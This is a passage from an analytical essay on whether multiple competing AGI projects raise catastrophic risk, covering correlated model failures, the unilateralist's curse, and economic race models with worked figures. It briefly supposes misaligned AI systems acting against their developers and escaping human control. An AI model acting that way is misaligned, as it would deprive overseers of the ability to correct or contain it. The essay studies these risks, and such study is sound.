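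It can still be much rarer for every system to fail than for any particular one to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. The best was wrong on 9.5 per cent of questions, but all fifteen were wrong on only 1.6 per cent, about a sixth as many. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been almost zero. Yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent of questions, fewer than the best model alone, because voting often produced a wrong answer even when some model had given the right one.

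Forecasting studies express the overlap as an effective number of forecasters. If the errors of k forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps about as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models. By this formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters; the paper's own figure is 1.3. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4. These figures apply to averages, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the chance of at least one failure. But they suggest that ten projects built on the same open-weight model could count as little more than one project with respect to the flaws they inherit from it.

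*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on much of the same public text and test their models on the same benchmarks, which helps explain the overlap. Developers may also start from the same base model or train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation that can pass on the other model's mistakes. The paper cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

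How much correlation researchers find also depends on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that changing this baseline, or the choice of models and questions, can drastically change the conclusions. If some questions are harder than others, models will miss the hard ones together even if they have nothing else in common, so a baseline that accounts for difficulty leaves less agreement to explain. The choice of baseline matters for judging whether AI models are too alike, but it matters less for estimating the risk from many projects, because if every project finds the same part of alignment hard, their failures will coincide whether or not their systems are alike.

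The larger uncertainty is whether ordinary mistakes help predict grave ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Independence is even harder to establish for AGI, because nobody can build it enough times to measure how often it causes a disaster.

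Correlation probably also varies with the type of danger. A flaw in a common training method could make many systems act against their developers' intentions at once. But each company decides for itself whether to leave out safeguards against misuse, and model errors on law exams are little evidence of how it will decide. If this is right, the number of projects matters most for dangers from carelessness and least for dangers from shared ignorance of how to align AGI.

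### One bad draw or one good project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

Aaron Scher adapted the urn to AGI in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong that followed Forethought's essay on whether the West should have a single AGI project. In Scher's version, each ball is an AGI system instead of a type of technology. Some systems are aligned and some misaligned, in proportions that depend on how good alignment research is. More projects draw more balls, and Scher thinks a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good.

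Scher treats the risk of repeated attempts as separate from racing and the unilateralist's curse. A race would make each new system more likely to be misaligned and lead to new systems sooner, and the curse arises because actors disagree about how dangerous a step is. But even projects that weren't racing and agreed about the dangers would take the same risk more often than necessary. Scher would prefer a controlled process in which developers inspect each new system carefully and use the aligned ones to improve alignment research before anyone builds another.

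The same arithmetic applies to theft. In another of Scher's examples, with invented numbers, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single central project. With three projects, they must divide their efforts, and their chance against each falls to 33 per cent, but their chance of breaking into at least one rises to 70 per cent.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the essay, replied that one responsible project might make the others safer. It could find a way to align AGI and share the method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that safe methods can be commercially viable. His co-author Rose Hadshar worried more about a misaligned system that had no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

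Scher doubted that good results would spread so easily, since companies would have to give valuable secrets to competitors. If a project did find and share a solution to alignment, Scher estimated a 75 per cent chance that this would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe. The estimate was 30 per cent for convincing evidence of danger and 20 per cent for better safety practices. Davidson answered that a project could keep its method secret and use its aligned AI to examine other companies' systems, or win customers by proving that its own system was safe.

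Davidson also argued that it is better to have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40 per cent chance of solving it. Suppose five independent projects each have a 40 per cent chance of building a safe system. There is then a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, a 99 per cent chance that at least one fails, and a 91 per cent chance that the world gets both safe and unsafe systems. Since both are very likely to appear, the dispute is about what happens when they coexist.

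Let w be the chance that unsafe systems cause a catastrophe when safe ones also exist. Assume that a catastrophe is certain if every system is unsafe, and that a lone project is no safer than each of the five. With the numbers above, one project has a 60 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and five have a chance of about 8 per cent plus 91 per cent of w. Five projects are therefore less dangerous than one if w is below about 57 per cent.

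If each project instead has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, five projects are less dangerous than one only if w is below about 22 per cent. When a single project would probably be safe anyway, more projects bring little benefit and mainly add chances of failure. But an unsafe system would then usually face four safe ones, which should make it easier to contain.

Correlation reduces the difference between one project and five. If the correlation is a shared draw, as in the earlier table, these break-even points don't change. Someone who thinks attack beats defence will still prefer one project, but less strongly.

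### The balance of attack and defence

Scher expects w to be high. If one side tried to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced side tried to protect it, Scher thinks the destroyers would win, because people are easy to kill and cannot be revived, and threatening a few of them may be enough to seize control. Scher also points to mass shootings, the 8 per cent of American presidents who were killed in office, and technologies such as engineered pandemics that seem to favour attackers. On this view, an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

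Some of these examples show only that defenders cannot prevent all harm, not that they lose. Assassins have killed presidents, but the American government survived every time, and no mass shooter has taken over a country. Scher accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be very hard. The pandemic example is stronger because Bengio's point about the time needed to find a cure applies to it.

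In another comment, Scher expects superintelligent AI to bring about a century of technological progress in five years. This would produce many lethal technologies, and aligned AIs would have to stop misaligned ones from using any of them. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one got through.

However, the threats, like the projects, may not be independent of one another. Restricting access to advanced computers, for instance, could block several threats at once. Scher regards most defences of this kind as forms of central control over AI development, but agrees that some would work. The danger from a bad draw therefore depends partly on what governments do, not only on technology.

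Davidson expects the benefits of a good project to far outweigh the harm from a bad one at AI's current level of ability and for the next few years. He thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, he said he had become more worried about races, and judged two projects probably better than one but also better than six.

The distinction between now and later seems right. As long as the damage from an unsafe system is limited, other developers can learn from it and correct their own systems. Each failure may then lower the risk of the next, which the simple formula does not allow for. Once a single failure could be irreversible, there may be no opportunity to learn. Bergal also describes a case in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it has too little defensive advantage to protect people from the unsafe systems that follow.

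Whether a good project can rescue the situation also depends on other people recognising that it is good. Scher expects that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check a technical argument that a family of AI systems is aligned. Davidson replies that everyone else could rely on a safety institute or regulator, as people already do with other complicated judgements. That might work if the experts agreed. But they would have no answer key for alignment like the one used to establish that some model was nearly always right on the Colombian law test. If every developer copied a method that only seemed to work, their systems would all fail together.

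## What if some developers do not know of the danger or do not believe in it?

Developers may go ahead with a dangerous system because they have never heard of the danger, have heard the arguments and reject them, or accept the risk. Better information about the danger solves only the first of these problems.

Developers who are told of the danger often still don't believe in it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that people who know all the obviously relevant facts and have discussed them together often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile. Events can be more persuasive. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited his view after a wave of serious security holes came to light in October 2026. But waiting for such events is a poor way to learn about a disaster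 that nobody can undo.

A developer may know of the danger and still take the risk. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might keep going. More evidence about the danger would probably not change such a firm's decision, though evidence about its rivals' actions might.

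### The most optimistic developer decides

The unilateralist's curse is mainly a problem of disbelief. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N actors consider the same step, and all of them want to do what is best for everyone. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If F(−V) is the chance that one actor holds back, and the errors are independent:

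P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If five actors can each take the step, all of them hold back only 42 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. With fifteen actors, about the number of developers at or near the frontier, the chance is 93 per cent.

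The estimates are right on average, so the harm comes from acting on the highest one. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but only one person had to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few "could do little harm", brought them, and they later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The effect shrinks as the step's harm grows relative to how much people disagree about it. The chance that at least one of fifteen actors goes ahead falls to 29 per cent if the true value is −2, and to 2 per cent if it is −3. So the curse matters most when a step is harmful but its harm is hard to judge. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of advanced AI, which makes large errors likely even if the danger is great.

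Ignorance of a danger is worse than a random error in judging it, because a developer that does not know about the danger counts only the benefits of its system and will go ahead however bad the system's true value is. If it has the means to go ahead, a single developer like this can cause the harm that all the others had the good judgement to avoid.

The curse is weaker when actors' errors are correlated, but it doesn't require the errors to be fully independent. If half of the variation in the five actors' errors came from a shared source, such as the same misleading research, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be about 41 per cent, still well above the 16 per cent for a lone actor. Reading the same papers therefore only partly protects developers from the curse, and doesn't protect them from mistakes in those papers.

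### Training a model and releasing it

The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one actor is enough to take a step, nobody can undo it, and the actors' errors are at least partly independent. Publishing a model's weights meets all of these conditions. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the model performed about as well in simulated cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Whether or not Moonshot was right to release it, the decision made a model this capable public regardless of what other developers would have chosen.

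The curse is milder for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that it remains, because undoing a mistake is costly and the harm may happen before anyone notices. A model could help someone carry out an attack in the week before its developer withdraws it.

Training a model is easier to undo than releasing it, because the developer can delete a model that turns out to be dangerous, unless it has already escaped human control or thieves have copied it. Training also requires a great many chips, so far fewer actors can train a model than can alter or share one that someone else has published.

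Real developers can also watch one another, whereas the actors in the simple model decide alone. A developer that sees every rival holding back a certain kind of system has some evidence that releasing it would be a mistake. Whether the developer treats their caution as evidence depends on how much it trusts their judgement.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. One way to follow it is to share information before deciding. Sharing can resolve honest mistakes, but it is slow, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

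Actors can also correct their own estimates. If an actor's choice makes a difference only when everyone else has held back, it should consider what their reluctance implies about its own optimism. In one version of the model, the step is as likely to be good as bad, and the actors' errors are typically as large as the step's true value. With two actors, each should then go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54. With four, the estimate should be above 1.

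Actors can instead keep their opinions but let the group decide, by following a law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. With five actors and a true value of −1, a majority would approve the harmful step only 3 per cent of the time. A large group of American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They waited until a conference at Asilomar the following year had agreed on safety guidelines.

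National laws solve only part of the problem. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone obeys the law of their own country, the curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. If the fifteen frontier developers answered to three governments, each as likely to misjudge the step as a developer is, the chance that somebody would be allowed to take it would fall from 93 to 40 per cent, still far above the 16 per cent for a single decision-maker.

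*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the unilateralist's curse affects only naive actors. Suppose fifteen actors each have a 75 per cent chance of correctly judging whether a step is good. If they all follow their own judgement, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one takes a harmful step. Fully rational actors who judged the step good would go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, this would lower the chance of a harmful step to 43 per cent, but leave an 18 per cent chance that nobody takes a good one. A majority vote would approve a harmful step only 2 per cent of the time.

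Reasoning well helps, but much less than deciding together. It also works only if each developer regards the others as about as sensible as itself. A developer that thinks AI safety is nonsense will dismiss its rivals' caution and will not correct its estimate.

Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as examples and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress almost everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record is awkward for their argument, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have limited the curse.

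This is a good argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against a rule for steps that could cause large-scale, irreversible harm. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, doctors would have wasted some time, whereas a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe to publish cannot take it back.

Existing institutions can also make conformity unnecessary. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and places future AI in all three groups. Regulators have since begun to write rules for AI, but developers can still release a finished model without anything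 like the years of trials that a new drug must pass.

### When safety depends on the least careful

In a block of flats with a shared front door, every tenant's security depends on whoever is most likely to leave it open. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everyone. In a best-shot problem, by contrast, the result depends on the largest effort. If the boiler breaks down, for example, only one tenant needs to know how to restart it.

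In a weakest-link problem, people have a good reason not to shirk, because nobody else can make up for their carelessness. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would leave the work to others least often in weakest-link problems and most often in best-shot problems, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But a developer who doesn't know of the danger, or doesn't believe in it, lacks this reason to be careful.

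AI safety contains both kinds of problem. AI Impacts (2016) classes technical safety research as a best-shot problem, since one successful project could discover how to align a very powerful system for everyone. But if a single unsafe system can cause irreparable harm, every project able to build one must apply that discovery, and a project that does not believe in the danger has little reason to do so.

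Misuse is perhaps the clearest weakest-link case. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one sufficiently capable, poorly protected model, so excellent safeguards at nine companies achieve little if the tenth offers the same help without them. Loss of control may also be a weakest-link case, depending on whether safe systems could contain an unsafe one, which Scher and Davidson disagree about. If they could, the strongest defence would matter more than the weakest project. Ordinary failures are often less of a shared problem. When a badly tested system causes a power cut in one city, careful developers elsewhere have still protected their own customers.

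Where safety depends on the least safe system, a careful developer gains little by adding tests to a system that is already much safer than that one. It would do more good by giving its tests and safeguards to developers who lack them. That could work well with developers who do not know of the danger, but those who do not believe in it may not use what they are given.

### A rival that may never stop

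Disbelief can also affect developers that take the danger seriously. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, each of which improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. The risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and may rise but never falls as that technology advances. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger continues until both firms stop, after which they keep earning from what they have built.

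In the first case, each firm immediately sees when the other stops. A firm wants to continue while its profits grow faster than the rate at which disaster threatens. Fudenberg and Koh identify a ceiling, the point at which a firm would want to stop even if it assumed that its rival's technology would never improve again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes further. In every equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice, the race ends at or below this ceiling but goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

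In one of their examples, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms could go as far as 3.5, where the danger is nearly twice as great. Competition therefore adds risk, but only up to a limit, which stays the same with more than two firms.

Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to disaster until the rival finds out. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But the news may have to be very slow. In another example, if the model's unit of time is a year, continued racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and this equilibrium exists only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. When the news arrives quickly, both firms stop, although each waits a little in the hope that the other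 will stop first. They overshoot the ceiling by less when the news arrives sooner.

Whether firms trust each other to stop makes a bigger difference. Fudenberg and Koh next consider what happens when each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. A developer that has never heard of the danger, or does not believe in it, would behave the same way. Stopping when the rival is of this type is the worst choice, because the firm gives up its market and the danger remains.

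The same example shows how much trust is needed when news takes two years on average to arrive. If both firms stop at once, each receives a stream of profits worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race on, the risk of disaster cuts this to 1.2 times, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets only 0.7 times. The firms might agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped, which is worth 5.5 if the rival has stopped. Keeping the agreement therefore gains a firm about 4.5 if the rival is careful and loses it about 0.4 if the rival is reckless, so it is worthwhile if there is at least a 9 per cent chance that the rival is careful. Stopping first, without an agreed day, gains only about 2.1 if the rival is careful, so that chance must be at least 17 per cent.

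These cut-offs divide trust into three regions. The table's middle column applies the same formulas to firms that discount the future at 30 per cent a year instead of 10 and face a disaster rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1.

| Chance that the rival is careful, original example | Less patient firms, smaller danger | What two careful firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Below 64% | They never stop, and disaster is certain |
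| 9–17% | 64–90% | Either they both stop at once or they never stop |
| Above 17% | Above 90% | They can both stop at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the region of low trust, two careful firms may still race until disaster, because each fears that the other will not stop. How much suspicion this takes depends heavily on how much the firms value the distant future and how great they think the danger is. In the original example, each firm must be more than 91 per cent sure that the other is reckless. If each thought there was an even chance, the probability of an endless race between two careful firms would be at most about 4 per cent. But with less patient firms and a smaller danger, a 40 per cent suspicion is enough to make disaster certain.

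Faster news does not always help. A firm gains more by stopping first, because a careful rival will follow sooner, but it also loses less by waiting for confirmation. In the original example, suppose there is about an 8 per cent chance that the rival is careful. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about two years and four months, but not if it is somewhat faster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months. Better monitoring could therefore make matters worse before it makes them better, at least between rivals that hardly trust each other.

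Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms could stand for countries such as the United States and China. Governments can hide research and may know little about what their rivals' scientists believe, so news seems likely to travel more slowly, and trust to be lower, between countries than within one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may have to choose between advancing AI and slowing it with safety measures, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

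The results on trust cover only two firms, and having more rivals could make trust harder. If each of fourteen rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them is. In this model, however, a reckless rival adds danger only if it reaches the frontier.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that stays at the level it has reached, as it might if developers had already published the weights of a dangerous model. Stopping development then only keeps the danger from rising further. If the danger is high but no longer rising, the firms have no selfish reason to stop.

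### Computing power as a barrier

Developers who know nothing about AI safety probably rarely have the computing power to build a frontier model today. A team that can obtain thousands of chips and run them well has almost certainly come across the arguments about risk. But such a team may still reject those arguments or accept the risk. Mistral and xAI, for example, have the money and expertise to train strong models, and both received poor grades for safety.

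The barrier to building a capable model is also getting lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148 on its index of model abilities. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scores 126, although its training took more than three times as many calculations. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores about the same as Kimi K2.5, and Epoch estimates that its training took 86 times as many calculations as Kimi K2.5's, though it calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. If a modern chip can do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a thousand such chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about five and a half months. This leaves out failed experiments and the cost of skilled staff, but many more organisations can obtain a thousand chips than can build a frontier data centre.

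Downloading a model is easier still. Epoch found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public tests. For cyberattacks, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure.

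The need for computing power therefore keeps uninformed groups from being the first to create a dangerous ability, but not from obtaining it some months later. So these groups are more of a worry for misuse than for the first loss of control, which seems more likely to begin with a more capable model at a developer that knows about the danger. The delay is useful if companies and governments spend it fixing the weaknesses that closed models have revealed. During the same months, developers with nearly equal models decide whether to publish their weights, and a single developer that sees no danger in publishing can give these groups the ability.

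## Do more rivals make each developer less careful?

In the example of the two pizza shops, riders run red lights because the other shop's riders do. This shows how rivalry can make careful people careless, but not how careless they become or whether a third or tenth shop would make things worse. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of AI races to answer these questions. In all of them, two competing developers are less careful than one on its own. The effect of each further rival differs between models, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much of the danger from its own carelessness a developer has to take into account.

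### Capability against caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect this probability.

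The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if µ is 4.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

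If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams face the same choice and settle on the same safety level s. A developer could be in this position even if it knew exactly how many chips and engineers it had, because it might not know whether they are what AGI requires.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Extra rivals give it more teams to overtake but make it less likely to be near the front, and these effects cancel out. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because with probability s the winner's system works, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The benefit of the cut is therefore εse/µ.

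The cost is an extra chance ε of causing a disaster, but the team runs this risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With n teams, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. When µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 93 per cent for fifteen. Each additional team makes the others less careful, but by a smaller amount than the one before.

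More teams make the race more dangerous. Cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team is less likely to be the one whose safety matters, so it has less reason to be careful.

The risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent purely because the teams choose to be less safe. The number of attempts plays no part, since only one system is ever finished. In reality, several developers may finish their systems, and the effects of less care and more systems would then compound. If rivalry raised the risk of each of ten independent projects from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one unsafe system would rise from 40 to 65 per cent.

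### Enmity and nationality

Nationality is not one of the quantities in the formula, so it can matter only by changing one of them, most obviously enmity. An American company may dislike losing to another American company, but its government would probably find losing to China much worse.

The formula depends on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so doubling either has the same effect. With µ at 1, ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 take full precautions, while two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50 per cent risk of disaster. This supports the suggestion that two projects in hostile countries could be more dangerous than ten in one country. But nobody has measured the enmity between real developers, and the model uses the same value for every pair of teams, so it cannot represent companies that are more hostile to foreign rivals than to domestic ones.

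In some other models, the players are called states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has two such players, but they could just as well be companies, because nothing in their behaviour depends on having a territory, an army or laws.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas, first for two teams, then for five.

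| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 3, e = 0.5 | µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% / 80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% / 83% | 8% / 17% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% / 83% | 16% / 33% | 12% / 27% |

Five teams are at least as dangerous as two in all but one of the cases compared. The exception is when µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, which makes five teams slightly safer.

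A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions only when that capability is below e(n − 1) + 1, where n is the number of teams. If e is 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. With more rivals, more capable teams are therefore also tempted to cut precautions. But the most capable team still wins, so there is a danger only if even that team falls below the threshold.

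When µ is 3, the threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. There is a 25 per cent chance that both teams in a two-team race are below the threshold, and in a five-team race it is certain that all are. If the winner is below the threshold, its average risk of disaster is one in three with two teams but only one in six with five, because the best of five weak teams is usually close to the threshold. Multiplying these figures gives a total risk of 8 per cent for two teams and 17 per cent for five.

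When µ is 4, the chance that every team is below the threshold is 14 per cent with two teams and 24 per cent with five. The average risk the winner runs is the same as before, so the total risk is now 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When µ is 10, the total risk is 0.75 per cent with two teams and 0.04 per cent with five. So when skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk by making it more likely that a strong, unhurried team wins.

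The exception disappears when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then needs only enough speed to keep the second team from challenging it, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. It takes full precautions if the lead is at least e; otherwise, its safety is the lead divided by e. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, which makes the leader less careful. With µ at 3, the average lead is 1 with two teams but 0.5 with five.

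Real developers seem to be closely matched. Arbel and Tokson observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the leading companies change places on public leaderboards every month. If those companies can also see how close they are, the bottom row of the table may describe them best, and another strong rival would make matters worse.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high, it is also safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, but this second comparison depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

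In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022) model a race in which luck can affect who wins. They use a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If m is zero, chance alone determines the winner, and as m grows, the better-placed team becomes almost certain to win. They find that under most conditions, races are more dangerous when a lead is more decisive.

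In a simulation in a draft of the paper, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, the level at which a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge of the teams' positions is safer. Teams that discover they are nearly level still cut corners, but those that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Teams that cannot see their rivals never get this reassurance. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a different model and also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

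It is hard to say whether AGI is a decisive race in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it would be if progress came mainly from running known methods on more computers, because the developer with the most computing power could expect to win. A small lead matters much less if nobody knows which ideas will work.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. When the losers' precautions matter too, the danger grows, because weak teams cut more corners and every team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

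### Racing at an expected loss

Unlike the teams in these models, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) have a limited budget, which they must divide between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to bring doom.

They also identify a critical number of firms below which reaching AGI is worth the risk to a firm. When there are more firms than that, reaching AGI makes even the winner worse off on average, yet all of the firms keep racing.

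An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI safely and loses 300 if anyone's AGI causes a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever builds it first. Winning is then worth 70 per cent of 100 minus 30 per cent of 300, or −20, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the gain, and its expected result is −90. If it expects somebody to build AGI anyway, it is better off trying to be first. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from her school, UChicago Harris (2026), arguing that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

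An earlier paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), described how companies might get there step by step. One company cuts its safety spending to move up the ranking, which pushes its competitors down and gives them a reason to cut theirs. The paper suggested that this could continue until winning was barely worthwhile, but in the newer model it can continue beyond that point. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes a "suicide region", in which two rival states deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it.

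Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believed the chief executives of the main companies all wanted to disarm but could not do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them. This fits the model, but it would also fit executives who exaggerate the danger or believe they are more careful than everyone else. The critical number of developers must also depend on the size of the prize and of the danger, so nobody can say whether fifteen or so is too many.

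Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. With few firms, AGI is safer when it arrives because they spend enough of the extra money on safety, but with too many, it is more dangerous.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

A year earlier, one of these economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning, but if any developer exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

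Competition is still what makes people reckless here, because a developer without rivals has no reason to take any risk. But recklessness is greatest with two developers and then declines. Suppose that winning is worth a tenth as much as a catastrophe would cost, and that the chance of catastrophe rises steadily as restrictions loosen. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of a catastrophe is:

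1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning (here 0.1), and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the odds of winning. If α is 30, being 10 per cent stronger than a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating it by about 17, and the probability is 42 per cent with two developers, 32 per cent with five and 16 per cent with fifteen. If α is 3, the probabilities are about 7, 4 and 2 per cent.

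Polborn explains that with more rivals, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others die with it. Adding rivals therefore reduces the benefit of recklessness while leaving its harm to the developer almost unchanged.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's own system is dangerous only if that team wins, which is less likely in a larger field. In Polborn's model, all developers deploy their systems, so each can destroy the world even if it loses. More rivals therefore weaken each developer's reasons for care if the first AGI prevents all others, but this effect largely disappears if many systems end up in use together.

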